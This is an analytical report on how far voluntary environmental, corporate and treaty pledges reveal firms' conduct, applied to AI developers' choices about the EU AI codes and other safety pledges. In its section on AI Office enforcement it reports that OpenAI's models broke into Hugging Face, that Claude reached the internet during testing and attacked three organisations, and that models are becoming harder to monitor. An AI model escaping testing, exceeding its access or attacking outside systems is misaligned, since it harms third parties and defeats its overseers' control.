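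Firms were more likely to belong to the programme if they were large, had well-known names, operated in dirtier parts of the industry, or had high emissions for their size and sector. Treating membership as a sign of cleanliness would have been misleading on average, but only slightly, because the correlation between membership and relative emissions was 0.08. The correlation with firm size was 0.30, so membership was a better indicator of size than of relative emissions.

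Members also improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, by 0.045 a year on a scale where firms' annual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself at other times, which removes permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. At the level of whole firms, the estimated gap rose to 0.070, but this method relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were too few for a precise estimate. The evidence that Responsible Care brought no large improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

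The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After the programme began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. They also allow that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. Toxic releases are only one of the things the codes covered. The study left out accidents, for instance, because they are too rare to reveal much about a firm.

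Firms that left the programme between 1991 and 1996 looked much like those that stayed. King and Lenox considered whether clean firms were leaving to avoid association with dirty ones, and found no sign that they were.

The United Nations Global Compact, which began in 2000, asks for less than Responsible Care did. A chief executive sends a letter supporting its principles on human rights, labour, the environment and (since 2004) corruption, and the company reports its progress every year. Nobody verifies the reports. Until 2009 a company could go four years without filing one before the Compact removed it from its list of participants.

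Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, studied 2,950 listed American firms between 2000 and 2010, of which only 42 were members of the UN Global Compact. They used analysts' ratings of each company's "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste or a scandal over labour conditions at suppliers. They treat strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to remove. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel had earlier found some support for this distinction in the environmental ratings, where concerns were associated with actual pollution and strengths were not.

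Berliner and Prakash compared the change in each member's ratings after it joined with the change among non-members over the same years. Members gained about 1.1 more strengths than non-members, but also about 0.5 more concerns. When they compared members only with firms of similar size and profits in the same sector, both differences shrank but did not disappear. In a model designed for counts, the gain in strengths was no longer significant, and the increase in concerns was significant only at the 10% level.

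It seems safe to say that 42 large companies promised to respect the Compact's ten principles and then showed no improvement on the expensive ones. It would be a stretch to conclude that joining made them behave worse. Members already had more concerns than other firms before they joined, and a company that expects trouble may join for that reason. Controversies also depend partly on how closely people watch a firm. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found that members received more scrutiny of their strengths, with no clear difference for concerns.

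### What outside checks added

Responsible Care later changed its rules. The industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a new management system that replaced the old codes and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Berliner and Prakash date the programme's third-party monitoring to 2005, and cite a study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado in which members began to pollute less than non-members once monitoring was in place. This evidence is unusually helpful because it covers the same industry and largely the same promise with and without outside checks, although other things will also have changed between the early 1990s and the late 2000s.

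ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, involved outside auditors from the start. A facility reviews its environmental practices, draws up a management plan and assigns people to carry it out. It can declare itself compliant with the standard, but the International Organization for Standardization strongly encourages it to hire an independent auditor, and certified facilities face a new audit every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. The audit may also uncover violations of the law, but a facility can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved.

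Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air rules, 151 of which had certificates by the end of 2001. Over 2000 and 2001, certified facilities were in violation of those rules 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year.

Potoski and Prakash estimate that the true effect of certification was much larger, about 7 percentage points or 25 days a year. They first modelled which facilities would seek a certificate, using their past violations, emissions, inspections and surroundings, then adjusted the comparison for how joiners differed from other facilities. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the inference that certified facilities would otherwise have done worse than average. That may well be right, but it depends on the model, particularly the assumption that a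 plant's emissions affect its legal compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash argue that this assumption is reasonable because American clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than amounts of pollution, and they report that the result does not depend on it.

Plants with middling compliance records were the most likely to seek certification. Those that had always obeyed the rules or always broken them were each about half as likely to join. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the best plants may have had a good reputation already and the worst may have found the standard too expensive. In this case, a certificate helped outsiders rule out the worst plants but not identify the best.

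In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Prakash and Potoski extended the work to pollution and concluded that certified firms on average pollute less as well as complying better. But Berliner and Prakash list a British study in which certification didn't improve facilities' regulatory performance, and an American one that found no clear effect on environmental performance. Potoski and Prakash infer the auditors' contribution from interviews in which managers and regulators repeatedly said that the outside audit discouraged shirking, and did not test it separately.

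Voluntary pledges may not need an auditor if the public can see the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. It set numerical targets and deadlines, and companies already had to report those releases publicly. Khanna and Damon found that participants reduced their releases more than other firms did.

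### Early and late joiners

In the Climate Challenge programme, American electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. Each utility chose its own target and could leave without penalty. The industry's main trade association had helped create the programme, hoping to avoid regulation.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared 62 utilities that joined a voluntary agreement at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 that joined later and 49 that never joined. As a whole, participants emitted no less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than non-participants. Early joiners emitted significantly less than non-participants, but late joiners did not.

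An effect this large is hard to believe. By the paper's calculation, a utility that started at the national average of 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 and joined early would have reached 0.204 by 2000. That is a fall of 70%, and the paper's figure of 14.1% seems to be that fall divided by five years. The model also compares emission rates during the programme without including each utility's earlier rate, so some of the gap may have existed before anyone signed.

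Even so, early joiners differed from late ones. They had invested more in controlling air pollution before the programme began, while late joiners had invested less than even the utilities that stayed out. Early joiners were also larger, better known and more likely to belong to the trade association. They faced more pressure from politicians in their states and had helped write the programme's rules. A utility that joined in 1995 was probably better prepared than one that joined in 1997, but it may also have had more reason to worry about Congress.

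Delmas and Montes-Sancho think late joiners could take part in name only, because the programme already looked like a success and fewer people were watching. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI, where the first companies to sign the 2023 White House commitments scored higher than later ones. In both cases, it is unclear whether the early joiners were more willing or just larger companies.

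### Disclosing the harmless parts

A company can appear open by reporting nine minor kinds of pollution while omitting the one that does most of the damage. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou call this selective disclosure. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), they examined 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. The most damaging companies were less selective than others, even though they had the most to hide, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to international norms of openness.

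The researchers think heavy polluters are less likely to get away with selective disclosure because people watch them more closely. The study is observational, and companies in closely watched countries differ in other ways too. Still, it suggests that a disclosure that looks honest may reflect outside scrutiny more than the company's candour. In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), Marquis and colleagues propose that disclosure programmes adapt their requirements to each country's institutions.

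When a pledge has several parts, an observer learns little from counting how many a firm accepts. It is more useful to know whether the part the firm left out covers the harm it is most likely to do.

### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, 181 American chief executives signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, that committed them to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Critics and defenders have disagreed since about whether it meant anything.

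In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita asked each signatory's company who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that replied, 47 said their board had not approved it. Bebchuk and Tallarita reason that a chief executive who expected the statement to change how the company treated its shareholders would have taken it to the board first. Defenders replied that the companies were already run as the statement described, so there was nothing new to approve.

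If the defenders are right, the statement could not have changed much, but it might still have described the signatories accurately. Raghunandan and Rajgopal tested this in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* and found that signatories had broken federal environmental and labour rules more often than other firms in their industries and had paid more in penalties. Recorded violations depend partly on where inspectors look, so the finding doesn't prove that signatories treated workers or the environment unusually badly, but it makes it hard to argue that they treated them unusually well. Firms did not have to pass any test of past conduct to sign, and the statement contained no promise specific enough for them to break.

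### Whether anyone rewards a pledge

A signal works only if its audience acts on it, and most consumers have probably never heard of the programmes in these studies. Potoski and Prakash interviewed three managers of ISO 14001 facilities. Only one described the certificate as a signal to consumers, and another doubted that consumers recognised it. One manager, however, flew an ISO 14001 flag outside the plant.

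Regulators and business customers paid more attention. All nine environmental regulators Potoski and Prakash interviewed saw certification as some sign of commitment, although one said that very few would give a certified facility "an auto pass". Ford required its suppliers to be certified. Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013) note that some companies have also used membership of voluntary programmes to choose suppliers, and they examined when Global Compact membership is a useful sign that a supplier will be open about its impacts.

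Staying out can also draw criticism. Nine months after Climate Challenge began, a campaign group put the utility Virginia Power on a list of America's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. A utility that joined and did nothing would have escaped that criticism. Delmas and Montes-Sancho were puzzled that outsiders took so little interest in what participants did.

Investors and the press seem to have behaved similarly over corporate climate targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. About 60% met their targets and 9% missed them. The other 31% stopped mentioning their targets, so outsiders could not tell whether they had met them. Companies received better press coverage and higher environmental ratings when they announced their targets, but those that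 missed them suffered no detectable fall in share price, press coverage or ratings.

When firms face no penalty for missing a target, careless firms can promise as freely as careful ones. A firm's silence about an old target deserves more attention than it usually gets. Some of the 31% presumably met their targets and forgot to report it, but companies have good reason to publish a success.

### Treaty reservations

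States have long been able to accept only part of a treaty by attaching a reservation when they join, which excludes or changes the legal effect of particular provisions for that state. International law forbids reservations that conflict with the treaty's basic purpose, but governments often disagree about which ones do. The closest parallel in AI is a company that signs only some chapters of the EU code.

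Many human rights lawyers suspect that governments use reservations to get credit for joining a treaty while avoiding the duties that would constrain them. Saudi Arabia's reservation to the UN convention on discrimination against women fits this view. The kingdom declared that it need not observe any term of the convention that contradicts Islamic law, without specifying which terms those are. Several European governments objected that this left unclear what Saudi Arabia had agreed to.

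On another view, a government goes through a treaty clause by clause because it expects to have to keep it. A dictatorship whose courts will never enforce the treaty can accept everything, while a government that might lose a case in its own courts has reason to exclude what it can't or won't do. When the United States ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they had committed as minors. American states went on doing so until the Supreme Court stopped them in 2005. The reservation was an accurate forecast of what the states would do, but hardly evidence of concern for the right it limited.

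Neumayer (2007), in *Qualified Ratification*, tested the two views by asking which states attach reservations and similar statements to human rights treaties. He found that liberal democracies attached more of them than other states did. This favours the second view, because if reservations were mainly a tool of evasion, we would expect governments with poor records to use them most.

This evidence is about who makes reservations, and only indirectly about whether they keep the rest of the treaty. Democracies may also have more lawyers who look for conflicts with national law. And an average across many states is compatible with plenty of evasion, as the Saudi case suggests. The wording of reservations seems to be a better guide than their number. Other governments can tell what to expect from a narrow exception, but a sweeping one can leave them knowing less than an outright refusal would.

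A company gains less by declining a chapter of the EU code than a state does by entering a treaty reservation. A valid reservation normally releases the state from the provision, but the company still has the corresponding duties under the AI Act. This makes pure evasion a somewhat weaker explanation for declining a chapter. However, Neumayer's result depends on governments expecting somebody to hold them to their commitments, and companies may not expect that of the AI Office.

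### Leaving together

Members of the United Nations-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021, promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, and the five other largest American banks followed within about a month. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left a sister alliance for asset managers in January 2025, and that alliance suspended its work a few days later. Several large European banks left the banking alliance that summer, and it closed in October 2025.

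The six competitors that left in the same month are unlikely to have all changed their minds about the climate. Republican politicians had accused alliance members of conspiring against fossil fuel companies, Texas and ten other states had sued BlackRock and two other asset managers, and Donald Trump had just won the presidential election. BlackRock said its membership had led to legal inquiries from public officials. Membership had become riskier for every American firm, so both sincere and insincere members had a reason to leave. An observer could conclude that none of the six valued membership enough to accept the added risk, but could not use their departures to rank them.

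Their later conduct was more revealing. Most of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate goals, but Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 target for financed emissions within a few months. It is also unclear how much the banks had given up by joining. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) found in *Business as Usual* that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to the polluting sectors they had targeted any more than other banks had. If membership had little effect on lending, leaving may have had little effect too.

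The firms that quietly left Responsible Care resembled the members that stayed, so their departures were uninformative. The banks' public departures were uninformative too, because all the banks faced the same pressure. Observers would learn much more from a firm that left alone when nothing outside it had changed.

### What made a pledge informative, and how AI differs

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King draws on this research to list what effective programmes have in common. Campaigners or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, an evaluator (often a third party) assesses compliance clearly and impartially, and members have a forum for revising the rules. He and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with nuclear power. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry institute, which twice passed its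 assessment of a member to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

These features also make a signature easier to interpret, as do precise targets. An early signing date helps too, provided that joining early requires some work, not just being large enough to be invited.

The EU code comes closest to the nuclear arrangement, since a regulator with legal powers backs it. The 2026 White House accord, with its outside auditors of internal controls, looks more like ISO 14001. But Potoski and Prakash could check whether ISO 14001 certification reflected how plants actually behaved because government inspectors separately recorded every certified plant's violations. AI has no comparable record, since nobody publishes a yearly count of dangerous capabilities that a company failed to notice, or an agreed measure of how carefully it tests its models.

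The small number of AI developers makes the effect of commitments even harder to estimate. Berliner and Prakash had only 42 members to study, which was already few, and the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord have fewer signatories still. With so few, a single unusual company can produce or hide a pattern, and researchers can't find a close match for each signatory among the companies that stayed out.

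AI companies also change faster than chemical plants. A plant's emissions in one year predict the next year's reasonably well, and King and Lenox had ten years of emissions data. An AI developer may have replaced its main model several times before a study of its conduct appears. The harms that matter most in AI may also be rare and very large. King and Lenox excluded accidents from their measure because they have these same features, even though the accident at Bhopal had made the industry want a pledge.

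## The EU code: full signatures, one-chapter signatures and refusals

### Who signed

On 1 August 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. Anthropic signed too. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had already said it would not sign.

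As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The list no longer included eight of the original 26 names: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-invent and Virtuo Turing. The Commission had added AI Studio Delta, the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, and the French software company LINAGORA.

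The eight did not necessarily withdraw, and the Commission doesn't appear to have explained any of the changes. According to its advice on signing, the Commission lists only signatories that agree to appear, and it accepts signatures from "potential future" providers as well as existing ones. A small company could therefore have signed before it had a model and dropped off the list when it decided not to build one. It could also have closed, changed its name or withdrawn. None of the eight is a well-known developer, and all the large companies that signed in full in August 2025 were still on the list 13 months later.

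The full signatories did not all take on the same amount of work. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, and OpenAI both signed the full code, but the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Perhaps half a dozen of the 21 full signatories therefore provide evidence about how companies respond to demanding safety rules.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the other large Chinese developers have not signed the code, and neither have Apple and Nvidia. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. But a company that mostly publishes its weights for others to download may have few European customers of its own and little to gain from the AI Office's goodwill. Unless it gives a reason for not signing, we can infer very little about how careful it is.

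### xAI's one chapter

xAI announced its decision on X at the end of July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach".

Under the Transparency chapter, which xAI declined to sign, a company completes a standard form for each model and keeps it up to date. The form covers the model's design and size, how the company trained it, where the training data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The company gives some of this information to businesses that build products on the model, and the rest to the AI Office on request, but it doesn't have to publish the form.

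The Copyright chapter affects how a company gathers data. A signatory writes and follows a copyright policy. When it collects material from the web, it must not bypass paywalls, and it must avoid sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers. It must also respect robots.txt, the file that tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. It takes steps to stop its models from reproducing protected works and gives rightsholders a way to complain. Signatories also publish information for rightsholders about the crawlers they use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

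Like every provider, xAI must still publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, according to the Commission notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It gave up the easier way to prove compliance and some of the leniency that signatories hoped for. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The article's opening summary listed xAI with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as companies that had signed on, so xAI still got some of the publicity of a full signature.

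xAI's choice to sign only the safety chapter may show that it cares about safety, but it gives no reason to rank xAI above OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which signed that chapter and the other two. The safety chapter is by far the longest of the three and probably the most expensive to follow. It requires a safety framework, tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and reports to the AI Office on serious incidents. A company that wanted as few obligations as possible would have left it out.

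Fear of copyright lawsuits doesn't explain xAI's decision not to sign the copyright chapter well. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all defending copyright suits when they signed it, and Anthropic agreed a few weeks later to pay authors $1.5 billion. The first prominent copyright suit against xAI came only in December 2025. If legal exposure had decided who opted out, those three companies would have been more likely to opt out than xAI. xAI's objection was at least consistent with Musk's earlier views. When Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey posted "delete all IP law" in April 2025, Musk replied that he agreed.

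Copyright also doesn't explain why xAI declined the Transparency chapter. It may have declined both chapters to keep its training data secret. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that this would expose trade secrets. But declining the EU chapters gave those secrets only limited protection, because the Act requires all developers to publish a summary and the AI Office can demand the rest.

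The more sceptical view, that xAI signed up to duties it already had, can't by itself explain why it chose one chapter over the others. Article 55 of the Act applied to its most advanced models whether or not it signed, and it had promised a safety framework in Seoul, which certainly made signing easier. But xAI also had duties under Article 53 on transparency and copyright, the subjects of the two chapters it didn't sign.

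The best explanation may be that refusing the safety chapter would have embarrassed xAI more than refusing the others. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for over a decade, so his company would have had to explain rejecting safety rules. He had made no comparable promises about copyright. If so, the signature shows that xAI found the safety chapter tolerable and cared about its reputation on safety, but not that it would give up more for safety than its competitors would.

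### Meta's refusal

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the company's refusal to sign the code on 18 July 2025, writing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He said it created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

Meta could have kept those objections and still signed only the Transparency chapter, which mostly involves filling in a form. The Commission had already explained in its advice that month what a company would lose by opting out of a chapter, and xAI used that option about two weeks later. Meta could also have signed the chapter at any time since, but it was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026.

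Kaplan didn't say which measures went too far, but some go beyond the Act's text. For instance, Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law, and the code adds a contact point for complaints and safeguards against infringing output. The Commission's finding that the code is adequate means that following it is enough to comply with the Act. A company might still be able to comply by doing less, so the finding doesn't contradict Meta on this point.

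The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to accept, because a company that doesn't sign has to guess what the AI Office will accept instead. Meta may have thought that promises in loosely worded chapters would give regulators more to hold against it. Companies also had little official guidance at that point, since the Commission published its guidelines on the rules for general-purpose models on the day Meta refused (PPC Land, 2026).

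Meta may also have refused to sign because it publishes its model weights. The safety chapter commits companies to monitoring a model's risks after release, and the AI Office has told signatories that this can include analysing how people use the model. Meta can't see what people do with copies of its Llama models on their own computers. But Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs also publish weights, and both signed, so publishing weights did not make signing impossible. The rules might still have been harder for Meta to follow because its open models were larger or more widely used.

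Lawsuits are another possible reason for Meta's refusal. French publishers and authors sued the company in Paris in March 2025 over books in its training data, and American authors were suing it in California, so it might not have wanted to promise more on copyright than the law requires. But OpenAI signed the Copyright chapter even though the German music rights society GEMA had sued it in Munich over song lyrics. Lawsuits over books also give Meta no obvious reason to reject the other two chapters.

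Meta may also have been bargaining. The Commission had fined it €200 million in April 2025 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and the American government was critical of the code. A public refusal from one of the largest developers could have strengthened the case for delaying or weakening the rules. PPC Land reports that the EU provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028. But the Commission still gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule, so if Meta was bargaining over those, it didn't get what it wanted.

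The lawsuit and open-weights explanations each fit one chapter much better than the whole code. Meta's own explanation fits the whole code, but it is vague enough to fit almost anything. It seems most likely that Meta preferred to argue with the AI Office about the law rather than accept the drafters' interpretation, and thought it could bear the consequences. Either a company with strong internal safety testing or one that hoped to do less might make that choice, so the refusal alone is only weak evidence that Meta is careless.

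### Companies that complained and signed

Meta's decision was more unusual than its objections, some of which Google shared even though it agreed to sign. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, criticised a draft of the code in February 2025 as a step in the wrong direction. When Google announced in July that it would sign the final version, Walker warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. His complaints also overlap with xAI's.

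Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in early July 2025 in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. About a week later, Mistral said it would sign the code. Kaplan cited the same appeal in support of Meta's refusal to sign, so public complaints about the law are evidently a poor guide to who will sign the code.

Developers had also influenced the text before deciding whether to sign it. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that model developers got dedicated workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while most other participants had far less access. Some commitments became less demanding over successive drafts. The March 2025 draft would have committed signatories to making reasonable efforts to learn about protected works in datasets collected by others,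 but the final Copyright chapter contains no such measure.

This timing doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change, because hundreds of organisations commented on the drafts and the Commission wanted a code that major developers would sign. Groups representing rightsholders thought the final text was too weak, so "over-reach" seems to be a judgement about how much the chapter should require, not a fact about it.

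A full signature reveals less about what developers would sacrifice if they first lobbied the drafters into removing the measures they disliked most. American utilities that joined Climate Challenge early had likewise helped to write its rules. Lobbying makes Meta's refusal more informative, however, because Meta also tried to influence the code and still found the softened version unacceptable.

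Signatories can keep discussing their commitments in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Uuk reports that at its meeting on 17 July 2026, participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company might release a less safe model if competitors had already begun to do so. The AI Office replied that companies could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and proper procedures. A company outside the taskforce can still talk to regulators, but it has less influence over how they interpret the code for everyone else.

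### The 2026 labelling code

A second European code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, offers another test of how Meta and xAI make these decisions. It supports separate duties in Article 50 of the Act, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Section 1 covers how developers mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Section 2 covers how organisations that use AI label deepfakes and some published text. The European Commission lets organisations sign either section on its own, but not individual commitments within it.

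The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed Section 1 and 219 had signed Section 2, so 56 had signed both. The table compares the largest developers' choices on the two codes.

| Company | General-purpose code | Labelling code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | All chapters | Section 1 |
| Amazon, IBM | All chapters | Not signed |
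| xAI | Safety and Security only | Not signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Section 1 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Not signed | Not signed |

Meta signed, so it does not reject European codes on principle. Signing only Section 1 was not unusual, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI did the same.

The commitments Meta accepted require real work and are much more specific than most of the 2023 White House commitments. For images, audio and video, signatories must combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. They must also watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and offer a detection tool, which a company of Meta's size must provide free. According to PPC Land, signatories must make their detection systems work together by February 2027.

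But Meta had already done some of this. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, dates the company's labelling policy to February 2024 and points to its work with industry groups on tracing where content comes from. Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy in Europe, also warned against a growing number of labels and more regulatory complexity. Google gave a similar warning when it signed a few days earlier.

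Staying out of the labelling code is also more inconvenient. A company outside the general-purpose code has to convince only the AI Office, but the European Commission says that different national authorities will each assess a company's alternative measures for labelling. Meta could therefore object just as strongly to both codes and still find it worthwhile to sign the labelling code.

The comparison does not show which of Meta's reasons for refusing the general-purpose code was decisive. The labelling code doesn't deal with copyright in training data or the risks of publishing powerful models, so Meta's decision to sign it is consistent with either concern, and also with its stated view that the general-purpose code exceeded the law. Fines were a year away in July 2025 and only days away by July 2026, but approaching enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because Meta still hadn't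 signed the general-purpose code a month after fines became possible.

xAI's absence is harder to interpret, and it appears to have given no public reason. Its chatbot Grok generates images, so the marking duties apply to it, and the labelling code has none of the copyright provisions that xAI criticised in 2025. This suggests that xAI's reluctance to sign European codes extends beyond copyright. On the other hand, Amazon and IBM signed every chapter of the first code and are also missing from the second.

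xAI's case deserves somewhat more attention than theirs because of the harm its product had already done. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok. Marking such images as artificial would not have stopped anyone from making them, so even here the missing signature is a minor piece of evidence beside the incident itself.

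### What the AI Office did with its new powers

The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before that date, argued that the Office's first months of enforcement would influence whether companies took the code seriously. The Office can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information.

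The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler says the requests showed that the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he has seen the process from their side, but he also has an interest in telling them that it is demanding. If he is right, a company that refuses the code still has to measure itself against it. That would give some support to Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the law, and would make refusing to sign a less useful way to avoid the code.

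Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they would prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. Some providers did not receive these questions, she said, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

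The Commission sent the other group, more than 30 companies, questions about copyright. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Both criteria concern a company's conduct, so a company could be chosen or passed over whether or not it had signed the code.

Only 21 companies are publicly listed as signatories of the Copyright chapter, so at least ten of the recipients are not listed as having signed it. That doesn't show that the Commission singled them out, because many more companies have not signed the code than have, and a neutral selection could easily have produced the same result.

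Virkkunen's remark about close contact is consistent with the Commission's earlier warning of extra requests for non-signatories. Signatories meet regularly with the AI Office, so they may need fewer formal letters. But *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reports that the Commission did not name the recipients or say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

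The toughest publicly known treatment fell on OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the full code. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could even recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall in public over specific incidents.

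The Commission sent both companies formal questions in October. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information so far and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

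A full signature did not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from regulators after a serious incident. These incidents became public when the companies disclosed them, so it would be unfair to conclude that signatories are more dangerous than other companies. A developer that monitors its models less closely, or does not disclose what it finds, would look safer on this evidence. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme may have appeared to pollute more than other firms for a similar reason.

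It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. The law exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and legal experts doubted that the Commission's powers covered such incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

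In a November letter, the Future Society, other campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the code fully. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Such checks would make signatures and refusals easier to interpret, as would a published list of who received the August requests. Without that list, nobody outside the Commission and the companies can tell whether Meta has faced more questions than Google.

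## The same firms compared across the American, Seoul and Paris pledges

Google and Meta differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute their opposite decisions on the EU code to any one difference. Comparing Meta's own decisions across pledges removes part of this problem. A company that signs one pledge and rejects another usually has the same leadership, business model and lawsuits both times, so its decisions probably differ because of the text, the government offering it or the timing. King and Lenox similarly compared each chemical firm with itself in other years.

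The method is cruder for AI developers because they have had only a handful of pledges to sign since 2023, and some of them changed considerably over that time. Musk announced xAI only nine days before the first seven companies signed in Washington. By December 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* listed SpaceX in xAI's place among the companies behind the White House accord.

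### Ten firms and five pledges

The table covers the four texts discussed so far and the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted on 9 November 2026. A dash means the company is not known to have been invited. The last column is based on the lists that governments had published by 10 November.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
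|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Signed | All chapters | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | July | Signed | All chapters | Signed | Signed |
| Google | July | Signed | All chapters | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft | July | Signed | All chapters | Not signed | Signed |
| Amazon | July | Signed | All chapters | Not signed | Not signed |
| Meta | July | Signed | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |
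| xAI | — | Signed | One chapter | Signed | Not signed |
| Nvidia | September | Joined later | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Mistral AI | — | Signed | All chapters | — | Signed |
| Zhipu | — | Signed | Not signed | — | Not signed |

The hosts' lists of who signed are more reliable than the companies' own accounts. For example, in an update for the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI called itself a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which only governments signed.

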